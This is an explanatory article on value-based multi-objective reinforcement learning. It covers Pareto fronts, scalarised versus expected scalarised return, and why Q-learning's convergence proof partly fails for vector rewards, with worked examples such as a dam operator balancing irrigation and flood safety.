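# Value-based reinforcement learning with vector rewards: methods and convergence

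## What changes when a reward has several parts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a single number that the agent receives after each action. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list, with one entry for each thing the designer cares about, such as a car's travel time and fuel use, or a drug's benefit and side effects. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how much reward will follow each available action and use those estimates to choose an action. These methods have strong mathematical guarantees when the reward is a single number, but only some of the guarantees hold when it is a list. The first difficulty is defining "as much reward as it can" when there are several kinds of reward.

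### The single-reward case

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. For the operator of a dam, the state at each step could be the lake's level, and the action how far to open the gates. The action and chance together produce the next state, and a reward follows. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

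A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each run of a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return of that run is their sum, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy from a state s is the average return over all the runs that could follow:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

E is the average over random outcomes. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10.

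The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

In words: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action a′ in the state s′ where the agent lands. An agent that knows the odds can solve this by value iteration, which means putting a guess into the right-hand side, reading a better guess off the left, and repeating. Q-learning does without the odds. After each real step the agent nudges its estimate towards what it has just seen:

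Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next Q-value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the estimate, so the agent raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 2.35. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates reach the optimal Q-values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a table. The proof works because each round of updates shrinks the error on average.

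### Reward vectors and dominance

Farmers downstream of a dam want the lake full in spring so there is water to release in the growing season, while people on the shore want it low enough not to flood their houses. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use this case to describe how engineers commonly handle such conflicts. The engineers set a large penalty for a flood, a smaller one for each dry field and a bonus for electricity, then add these into a single reward. They train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

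The alternative is to keep the parts separate, using a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as an ordinary Markov decision process, but after each action the agent receives a reward vector with one component per objective. The discounted sum of these vectors along one run is the return vector, and its average over runs is the policy's value vector. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that the value vector of a fixed policy obeys the familiar recursion, in which value is the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Evaluating a policy is therefore no harder in principle than with a single reward, but choosing between policies is.

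Suppose the operator has four policies, and every run of a given policy turns out the same way. The first component scores irrigation and the second scores flood safety. The last three columns of the table show three different ways of turning each vector into one number.

| Policy | Value vector | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
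| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| D | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B gives more irrigation and more safety than D, so nobody who wants more of both would pick D. B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from A to B gains 4 units of safety and loses 6 of irrigation, and we cannot tell from the vectors alone whether that is a good trade. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of value vectors that no other policy dominates.

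When values are single numbers, any two can be ranked, and the best policy from a given state is the one with the highest value. Value vectors have only a partial order, so "the best policy" is undefined until someone chooses how to rank them. One way is to use a utility function, which turns a vector into a single number to maximise. The three utility functions in the table give different results: equal weights produce a tie between A and C, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rank A highest, and the smaller-of-the-two rule ranks B highest. Another way is to rank the vectors directly. An operator who compares irrigation first and uses flood safety only to break ties is applying a lexicographic ordering, and chooses A.

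The two weighted columns are examples of linear scalarisation, where the utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. This is the most convenient choice because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so the designer can apply the weights to each reward vector as it arrives and use an ordinary single-reward algorithm on the result. The part of the Pareto front that is best under at least one set of weights is called the convex coverage set. In the example, it contains A and C but not B, because B scores 4 under any weights that sum to 1, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5.

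The choice of ranking also affects what the agent learns. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) name the two changes that turn Q-learning into a multi-objective method: the agent stores a vector for each Q-value, and it uses the utility function to decide which action is best. The second change matters because the Q-learning update contains a "max", and a set of vectors has no maximum until something ranks them. For example, two agents might each update their estimate for a state one step before the operator's choice, with no reward on the way, no discounting, a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of (0, 0). The agent that ranks by the smaller objective treats B as the best next action and moves its estimate to (0.4, 0.4). The agent with the 0.7 and 0.3 weights treats A as the best and moves its estimate to (1,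 0), even though both agents have had the same experience.

### Policies that remember and policies that flip coins

A stationary policy depends only on the current state and applies the same rule at every step. A history-dependent policy may also depend on what happened earlier, even if only on how many steps have passed. Either kind can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each situation, or randomised, with probabilities over several actions. In a single-reward process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so algorithms can be limited to policies of that kind.

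With vector rewards, deterministic stationary policies are no longer always enough. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, adapt an example from the operations researcher Douglas White. There is one state, and three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action has the value (1/(1−γ), 1/(1−γ)), which is (10, 10) at γ = 0.9, and no other deterministic stationary policy dominates it. But a policy that alternates between the first two actions has the value (3/(1−γ²), 3γ/(1−γ²)), or about (15.8, 14.2), and it dominates always taking the third action whenever γ is above one half. The alternating policy is not stationary, because its choice depends on which action it took last.

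Randomising can achieve something similar. If the dam operator tosses a coin at the start of each season and follows A on heads and C on tails, the value vector is the average of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which is (5, 5) and dominates B. The Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and C only if the operator must use one of the four policies as it stands. If coin tosses are allowed, B is no longer on the front. Feinstein and colleagues give a case with the same structure, in which an even coin toss yields a Pareto-optimal vector that no deterministic policy can reach. They also cite a 2006 theorem showing that, among randomised policies, remembering more than the current state and the time adds no new Pareto-optimal value vectors.

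Whether choosing at random is acceptable depends on the task. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should choose a treatment that way, and Hayes and colleagues rule out any dam policy that has some chance of flooding the town below, however good its average outcome.

### The utility of the average, or the average utility

The value vector of the coin toss is (5, 5), yet no season ever turns out that way. Half the seasons end at (10, 0) and the other half at (0, 10). Whether the operator should mind depends on when the utility function comes in. Write G for the return vector of one run and u for the utility function. There are two standard criteria:

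Scalarised expected return (SER) = u( E[G] )

Expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[ u(G) ]

SER is the utility of the average return vector, while ESR is the average of the utilities of individual runs. Suppose the utility u is the smaller of the two objectives. The coin toss then has an SER of 5, because its average return is (5, 5), but an ESR of 0, because the smaller objective is 0 in every run. B scores 4 on both criteria, so it ranks below the coin toss under SER and above it under ESR.

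The two criteria always agree when the utility is a weighted sum. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 5 under both. They also agree when the process and the policy are both deterministic, since every run then gives the average return. They can disagree only when the utility is nonlinear and either the process or the policy is random.

SER fits when the benefit or harm depends on the average over many runs, and ESR fits when it depends on each run. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate SER with a logistics company that wants low fuel use and short delivery times across all its deliveries. The stock example for ESR is a patient, who will go through the treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. ESR can also fit a task that repeats often. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who travels every day. SER fits if the employer is relaxed, because early days make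 up for late ones, but ESR fits if the employer fines each late arrival.

Comparing value vectors can also mislead under ESR. In the example, the coin toss has value vector (5, 5) and dominates B, which has (4, 4), but its expected utility is lower. A method that stores only average return vectors cannot detect this because it does not keep the distribution of returns.

Under ESR, an agent also has a new reason to use memory, because the best action in a state can depend on the rewards already collected. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches a state with either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can finish by adding (4, 4) or (0, 5). The utility is again the smaller total. After (3, 3), the agent should take (4, 4) and end with (7, 7), since (0, 5) would give (3, 8). After (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and end with (5, 5), since (4, 4) would give (9, 4). If the two histories are equally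 likely, an agent that remembers which one occurred gets an average utility of 6. Without memory, always taking (4, 4) averages 5.5, always taking (0, 5) averages 4, and choosing by coin toss gives an average between those two.

A third possibility is to apply the utility function to each reward vector as it arrives and add up the results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this the return of scalarised rewards. Suppose utility is the smaller component of a vector, and an agent acts twice, without discounting, and can receive (10, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 10) each time. Taking (10, 0) and then (0, 10) gives a total of (10, 10), which has a utility of 10, but applying the utility function at each step gives 0 both times, for a sum of 0. Taking (4, 4) twice scores 8 under either method. Scoring each step separately makes sense when the harm done at each step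 matters on its own. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car's collisions, where many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash.

They also argue that one problem can need all three criteria together. Their example is a work schedule for staff who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day harms a worker immediately, the dose accumulated over a month causes a different kind of harm, and low exposure over years causes another. These harms correspond to utility per step, per run and on the long-run average. In their simplified numerical version, with three workers and three tasks, each criterion alone leads to a different schedule, and optimising for all three together leads to a fourth. They know of no existing method that handles the combination. The example is small and its harm curves are invented, but the point about timescales does not depend on the numbers.

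### One policy or a set of them

If the designer knows the utility function before training starts, the agent needs to learn only one policy, but often nobody knows it yet. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must weigh passengers' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and planning takes too long to repeat every day. It is better to compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for every possible price. In other cases, the weights never become explicit. A committee may be unable to agree on what a beautiful view is worth but still be able to choose between two finished plans. Researchers call methods for the first situation single-policy and methods for the other two multi-policy.

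The required size of the set depends on what the designer assumes. If the utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, A and C are enough. If it could be any function that rises with each objective, and coin tosses are not allowed, the set must also include B. If coin tosses are allowed and SER is the criterion, A and C are enough again, because tossing a suitably biased coin between them produces every point on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes above B. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front, the goal in much of the literature, is necessary only for unknown nonlinear utilities with deterministic policies, a conclusion they had not seen stated before.

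Seeing several policies can help even when an engineer believes the preferences are settled. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings and found better policies. This is a single case, but it shows that an engineer who tunes a reward by hand and stops at the first acceptable behaviour cannot know how much better the alternatives were.

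### Origins

Work on dynamic programming with vector values predates reinforcement learning and goes back at least to a 1965 paper by Brown and Strauch, who showed that Bellman's principle of optimality holds for a general class of ordered returns over a finite number of steps. Interest grew among operations researchers around 1980 for a practical reason. According to the software guide *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, a survey for the journal *Interfaces* found that the multi-objective nature of real problems was one of the main obstacles to using Markov decision processes. For the theory, later authors most often cite White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), which extended the Bellman equation from single values to sets of Pareto-optimal vectors. Mifrani's *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (2023) showed that White's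 central theorem fails under his own assumptions, and repaired it by allowing policies that also depend on past states.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the subject in the 1990s. In 1998 Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, extended Q-learning to reward vectors that a fixed ordering ranks from worst to best. Their example was a hungry donkey between two plates of food, which risks having one plate stolen whenever it goes to eat from the other. The donkey's first priority was to eat enough to stay alive, and its second was to lose as few plates as possible. Roijers and colleagues later published a survey that classified the literature by utility function and type of policy, and Hayes and colleagues turned that classification into practical advice in their guide. Researchers are still working out the foundations. In November 2026, Feinstein and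 colleagues established a set-valued Bellman equation for processes that run forever under randomised policies, and they knew of no earlier one.

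## Why does ordinary Q-learning converge, and which step fails for vectors?

Ordinary Q-learning converges for two reasons. First, each exact backup, which applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once, brings any two tables of estimates closer together. Second, random samples can then replace the exact averages, as long as the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The sampling argument still works with reward vectors, but once the agent chooses between actions, a backup is no longer guaranteed to bring the tables closer together. A small change in the estimates can change which vector is best, and the new choice may be very different from the old one, whereas the maximum of a list of numbers would change only a little.

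### Why each backup shrinks the error

Write T for the rule that turns one table of Q-values into the next:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The distance between two tables Q and Q′, written ‖Q − Q′‖, is the largest difference between matching entries. The proof uses the fact that if matching entries of two lists differ by at most d, then the lists' maxima also differ by at most d. For example, the entries of (5, 3) and (4, 4.5) differ by 1 and 1.5, and their maxima, 5 and 4.5, differ by 0.5. The bound holds even though the maxima are in different positions, because the entry matching the 5 is at most d smaller, and the second list's maximum is at least as large as that entry.

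Now back up both tables. The reward is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract. What remains is γ times an average of differences between maxima, and none of these exceeds ‖Q − Q′‖. Therefore

‖TQ − TQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖

A contraction is an operator that multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most a fixed factor below one, here γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on tables like these has exactly one fixed point, a table with TQ = Q, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting table. Each backup changes the table by at most γ times as much as the previous backup did, so the changes add up to a finite total and the tables converge to a fixed point. A second fixed point is impossible because T would leave the distance between the two unchanged instead of shrinking it.

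If the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the true value is 10. Value iteration starting from 0 produces 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. After 50 rounds, the error is about 0.05.

The fixed point of T is also the best value that any policy can achieve. A backup that uses the best next action gives at least as much as one that uses a given policy's action, and raising the entries of a table never lowers the entries of its backup. So if both backups are applied repeatedly from the same starting table, the policy's values never exceed those of T. An agent attains the fixed point by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Several actions may tie for best, but Watkins and Dayan point out that the optimal Q-values are unique even when the optimal policy is not. Tied actions have the same value, so the backup is the same whichever one the agent picks.

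### Replacing averages with samples

Q-learning cannot compute the average in T, so it uses one observed reward and next state instead. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain why this works for Q-values. In the Bellman equation for Q-values, the maximum is inside the average, so a single sample of r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is an unbiased estimate of that average. In the equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average, and taking the maximum over samples introduces a bias. For example, suppose two actions each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best expected reward is 0.5, but the larger of two independent samples averages 0.75.

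Let Q* be the fixed point. Subtracting it from both sides of the Q-learning update gives a rule for the error at the entry that the agent updates:

new error = (1 − α) × old error + α × (backup error + noise)

The backup error is the entry of TQ − Q*, which is at most γ times the largest error in the current table. The noise is the gap between the sampled target and its average, and its own average is zero. The learning rates must make the noise cancel out without stopping the estimate from moving. The standard conditions, which carry the names of the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, apply to the learning rates at successive visits to each state-action pair:

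Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and make the estimate a plain average of the targets so far. Rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on break the first condition, so the initial guess keeps a weight of about 29% however long the agent learns. A constant rate of 0.1 breaks the second condition, so an estimate of a noisy reward keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 23% of a single reward's.

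*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) notes that the first condition also forces the agent to visit every pair infinitely often, because a finite number of learning rates cannot sum to infinity. Beyond that, how the agent explores hardly matters, because the update uses the best next action in the table, whatever the agent actually does next. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh et al., 2000) classifies Q-learning as "off-policy" for this reason. A proof for on-policy methods, which learn from the actions the agent actually takes, has to specify the exploration in more detail.

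Combining contraction with noise required new mathematics. According to Tsitsiklis (*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, 1994), the classical proofs for noisy iterations relied on a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance, but the Bellman operator is a contraction only in the largest-difference norm. His proof uses a series of decreasing upper bounds on the errors. Suppose that from some time on every error is at most 10, and γ is 0.9. Backups then pull the errors towards a level no higher than 9. The accumulated noise eventually stays below 0.45, and the remainder of the old errors also falls below 0.45, so from some later time every error is at most 9.9. Repeating the argument from 9.9 gives 9.801, and the bounds eventually shrink to zero. Each stage may take a very long time, so this argument gives no rate of convergence. Jaakkola and colleagues developed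 a similar proof at about the same time, and both proofs cover undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) uses the same decreasing bounds for problems in which the agent tries to reach a target.

Watkins and Dayan instead based their proof on an imaginary card game. Each experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the agent's initial guesses on the bottom card. A player who takes action a in state s searches down from the top for a card recording that pair. At each match, with probability α, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. Otherwise, the player keeps searching. The Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal values of this game, and as the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities approach those of the real process.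 Tsitsiklis called the argument very clever, but Jaakkola and colleagues objected that it was particular to Q-learning and hid the connection with the general theory of noisy iterations.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges, and the proof checker Lean has verified every step. Zhang formalized the proof because convergence proofs in this field are delicate and some published ones contain serious errors. His theorem covers an agent that explores with one fixed policy and uses the learning rate 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Here t counts all steps, whereas many earlier proofs kept a separate count for each state-action pair, which practitioners rarely do. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. When the samples are independent, Zhang allows any learning rates that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

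More recent work concerns speed. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the known convergence rates for contractions with noise from a Markov process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that classical Q-learning handles long horizons less well than methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan. All these guarantees assume a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

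### Evaluating a fixed policy still works

Now let rewards and Q-values be vectors, and suppose the policy π is given. The backup becomes

(T_π Q)(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Each component of the result depends only on the same component of the rewards and the table, so the backup amounts to a separate ordinary evaluation for each objective. When we subtract the backups of two tables, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the tables. That average cannot exceed the largest difference, so every component contracts by the factor γ. This argument doesn't need the fact about maxima, because the backup takes no maximum. If a policy earns (1, 2) at every step and γ is 0.9, its value vector is (10, 20), and the errors from a start at zero are (10, 20), (9, 18), (8.1, 16.2) and so on.

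The sampled version also converges. An agent that updates towards r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) runs one scalar learning process per objective, and the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues applies to each under the same conditions on visits and learning rates. Each component converges with probability 1, and because there are finitely many, they all converge with probability 1. The objectives can have different discount factors.

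A designer with a short list of candidate policies can therefore estimate all their value vectors and compare them under scalarised expected return (SER) with any continuous utility function, linear or not. Problems arise when the agent uses unconverged estimates to decide which policy to evaluate.

### A small change that switches the action

In multi-objective Q-learning, the backup copies the winning action's whole vector:

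(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a*) ], where a* is the action in s′ with the highest utility

This method is still in use. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), for instance, tests it with weighted sums and with a nonlinear alternative. A small example shows what happens to the contraction. It has equal weights of 0.5, zero immediate reward, a next state with two actions, and two tables that differ by a small amount ε.

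| | Table Q | Table Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| First action in s′ | (1+ε, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second action in s′ | (0, 1) | (0, 1+ε) |
| Action with the higher weighted sum | First | Second |
| Backup | (γ(1+ε), 0) | (0, γ(1+ε)) |
| Weighted sum of the backup | γ(1+ε)/2 | γ(1+ε)/2 |

The tables differ by at most ε in any entry, but their backups differ by γ(1+ε) in both components. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 grows to 0.909, whereas a contraction with factor γ would reduce it to at most 0.009. As ε shrinks, the backups stay about 0.9 apart, so the operator is discontinuous and cannot be a contraction, since every contraction is continuous. Changing the norm does not help, because finite tables that converge in one norm converge in all of them.

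The last row shows where the scalar proof fails for vectors. With scalar values, the old and new best actions have nearly the same value when one replaces the other, so the maximum barely changes. With vectors, the two actions have nearly the same utility, but one may be all irrigation and the other all flood safety, so the selected vector can change a lot.

If we measure only the difference in weighted sums, the two tables are ε/2 apart and their backups are 0 apart, so the contraction holds again. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, use a distance of this kind to prove convergence for their envelope operator, which handles all weights at once. Two tables at distance zero may still hold different vectors, so the proof guarantees the utilities in the limit but not the vectors when different ones have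 the same utility.

### What fixed weights guarantee

Losing the contraction does not prove that vector Q-learning diverges. With fixed weights there is in fact a strong positive result, and it takes only a few lines to derive. The vector update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

Let w be the list of weights and let q(s, a) = w·Q(s, a) be the weighted sum of a vector Q-value. Taking the weighted sum of both sides gives

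q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ w·r + γ w·Q(s′, a*) − q(s, a) ]

The agent picked a* because it has the highest weighted sum, so w·Q(s′, a*) equals max q(s′, a′). The update for the weighted sums is then exactly scalar Q-learning with the reward w·r, on the equivalent single-objective process that *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. Under the usual conditions, the weighted sums therefore converge to their optimal values with probability 1.

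A single update shows how vector Q-learning with a weighted sum matches scalar Q-learning. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the current estimate is (2, 1), the reward is (1, 0), γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the next actions have values (5, 0) and (1, 6). Their weighted sums are 3.5 and 2.5, so the update uses the first action, and the target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (5, 0) = (5.5, 0). The estimate moves to (2.35, 0.9), which has a weighted sum of 1.915. A scalar agent would start from 1.7, use the target 0.7 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.85, and also reach 1.915.

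Whether the vectors themselves converge depends on ties. Suppose every state has a unique best action under the optimal weighted values, and let g be the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Once every weighted sum stays within g/2 of its correct value, the best action in each state has the highest sum, so a* no longer changes. From then on, the vector update evaluates a fixed policy. This evaluation converges in every component from any starting table, so the earlier changes in a* don't prevent convergence.

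*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to priority orderings. Once the best actions for the higher-priority objectives have settled, the next component follows ordinary Q-learning over those actions alone. Its theorem also excludes ties, because it needs a positive tolerance smaller than the gap between any two actions' values.

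When actions tie, value iteration can converge to different vectors depending on its initial estimates, even without noise. Let state s lead to s′, where the agent chooses between states L and R. L gives a reward of (1, 0) forever, R gives (0, 1) forever, and the moves between states give no reward. With γ = 0.9, the value of L is (10, 0) and the value of R is (0, 10), so they tie when both weights are 0.5. Suppose the initial estimate is (1, 0) for L and zero for every other state. After n rounds, the first component of L's estimate is 10 − 9 × 0.9ⁿ and the second component of R's is 10 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. L therefore has the larger weighted sum at every round, and the estimate for s converges to (8.1, 0). If R starts at (0, 1) and every other state at zero, the estimate for s converges to (0, 8.1). The weighted sum is 4.05 in both cases. This casts doubt on the statement in *Welfare and Fairness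 in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that repeated backups lead to a unique vector table for any utility function.

Noise can prevent the vector from converging. Suppose the choice in s′ now ends the run, and one action gives a reward of (2, 0) or (0, 0) with equal probability, while the other gives (0, 2) or (0, 0). In each round the agent tries both actions once and then updates s once, with learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The leading action is the one with the larger total reward so far. The difference between the two totals is a random walk, so it changes sign infinitely often. The estimate for s is an average of all the vectors copied so far, so its first component is close to 0.9 times the share of rounds in which the first action led. That share never converges. By the arcsine law for random walks, there is about a 41% chance at any late round that one of the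 actions has led at least nine-tenths of the time. The estimate therefore keeps moving between (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), while its weighted sum converges to 0.45.

This wandering of the estimate does not harm an agent that cares only about the weighted sum, but it matters to someone who reads the vectors, for example to check how much flood safety a policy provides. When the estimate is (0.45, 0.45), an agent that follows the table will still take one action or the other and receive an average of either (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9).

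Exact ties occur only at particular weights. For example, two dam policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie only at equal weights, though these are a natural first choice. Near-ties are more common and cause similar behaviour for a long time. At weights of 0.501 and 0.499, the two policies score 5.01 and 4.99, so the vectors are guaranteed to settle only once the errors in the weighted sums fall below 0.01.

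A rule such as "pick the first action if they tie" rarely helps, since noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal. A designer who needs stable vectors can learn the weighted sums in a separate scalar table, treat actions as tied when their sums in that table are within a small tolerance, and always choose the same action from each tied set. If the tolerance is below the smallest real gap between sums, the tied sets eventually stop changing and the vectors then converge. However, designers generally don't know this gap in advance, a problem Skalse and colleagues acknowledge for their own tolerance.

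### Three questions to ask of any method

With a single reward, one short argument proves that a fixed point exists, that the iterates converge to it, and that it is optimal. With vector rewards, a proof of one of these properties may not establish the others. When the weights are fixed, all three hold for the weighted sums. Fixed points also exist for the vectors themselves, but the examples with ties show that the iterates may not converge to one.

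With a nonlinear utility, there may be no fixed point. White's one-state example shows this when γ is 0.9, the utility is the smaller component, and the agent at first has only the two actions with rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3). Always taking the first action is worth (30, 0). Taking the second action once and then returning to the first is worth (0, 3) + 0.9 × (30, 0) = (27, 3), which has the higher utility, 3 against 0. So if the table's values are based on always taking the first action, the agent will choose the second. By symmetry, if they are based on always taking the second, it will choose the first. No table is consistent with the choice it leads to, and value iteration from zero switches between the two actions on every round.

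Putting back White's third action, which gives a reward of (1, 1), restores a fixed point. If the agent always takes the third action afterwards, the three actions have values (12, 9), (9, 12) and (10, 10), and the third has the highest utility. Value iteration from zero selects it in every round and converges to (10, 10). But this fixed point is not optimal under SER, because alternating between the other two actions has a utility of about 14.2 instead of 10.

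## Which policies can a weighted sum of objectives find?

Fixed weights preserve the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning but limit which policies a designer can obtain. With positive weights, the best policy is always Pareto optimal. If policies may choose actions at random, every Pareto-optimal policy is also best under some weights, although a learner given those weights usually ends up at a corner of the Pareto front. Some Pareto-optimal policies cannot be found with any weights when policies must be deterministic.

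### What positive weights guarantee

Fixed weights turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process if all objectives share one discount factor, because the weighted sum of the discounted totals then equals the discounted total of the weighted rewards. With different discount factors, the relative weight of the objectives would change from step to step.

If every weight is positive, no policy can dominate one with the highest weighted sum. A dominating policy would be at least as good in every objective and better in at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher. This proof fails if a weight is zero. For example, an operator who gives flood safety no weight is indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 3), and may choose (10, 0) even though it is dominated.

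In the running example, no weights select B. With a weight of w on irrigation and 1 − w on flood safety, A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5, while B scores 4. If B were worth (5, 5), it would tie with A and C at equal weights, and at (6, 6) it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. At its actual value of (4, 4), B lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to C. An operator who cares about the worse of the two objectives, and who may not choose between policies at random, wants B but cannot get it by adjusting weights.

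### Random choices fill the dents

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, describe a process with only one decision. Neither action gives an immediate reward, but one leads to a state with reward (1, 0) at every later step and the other to a state with reward (0, 1). At γ = 0.9, the two deterministic policies have values (9, 0) and (0, 9). A policy that takes the first action with probability x has value (9x, 9(1 − x)), and every such policy is Pareto optimal.

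The paper offers this as a case where the weighted-sum method misses Pareto-optimal points. Strictly, each of these points maximises a weighted sum, because they all tie at 4.5 when the weights are equal. But an algorithm that returns a deterministic policy can return only one of the two ends.

The general argument uses discounted frequencies. For each state-action pair, add up the probability of being in that state and taking that action at each step, discounted by how late the step is:

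x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

The value vector is the sum of x(s, a) times the reward vector r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it depends on the policy only through the frequencies x(s, a). Choosing between two policies with one fair coin toss at the start gives the average of their frequencies, and a biased coin gives other weighted averages. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a stationary policy can reproduce the frequencies of any policy, even one that uses the full history. In each state s, the stationary policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. The set of attainable value vectors is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

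Averaging the discounted action frequencies of two policies can give a different value from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose an agent can stay in a state for a reward of (1, 0) or leave for (0, 1), which ends the run. With γ = 0.9, always staying has value (10, 0) and leaving at once has value (0, 1), so the midpoint is (5, 0.5). An agent that stays with probability 1/2 at each step gets only about (0.91, 0.91). The averaged frequencies are 5 for staying and 0.5 for leaving, so staying with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, gives the midpoint.

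Because the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. No attainable vector is better than such a point in every objective, so a straight line through the point (a plane, with three objectives) separates the attainable vectors from those that would be better. The slope of that line gives non-negative weights for which the point maximizes the sum. The set of Pareto-optimal points need not itself be convex, although Chatterjee and colleagues write that it is. For example, if the dam had a further policy worth (7, 7), the front would run from (10, 0) through (7, 7) to (0, 10), and the midpoint of its two ends, (5, 5), would lie below it.

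Later work extends the result to other settings. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats long-run average costs, where the attainable set is again convex, with flat faces and a deterministic policy at each corner. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can optimise any utility function of the averages that strictly improves with each objective. If the objectives have different transition probabilities or discount factors, each has its own table of frequencies, so the argument no longer applies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies objectives from different models of the same process and gives a sufficient condition for stationary policies to reach the whole front.

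All of this concerns average returns, and therefore scalarised expected return (SER). The agent that stays with probability 10/11 has the same average return as the coin toss, but the returns of its individual runs are distributed differently, so the two can differ in expected scalarised return (ESR).

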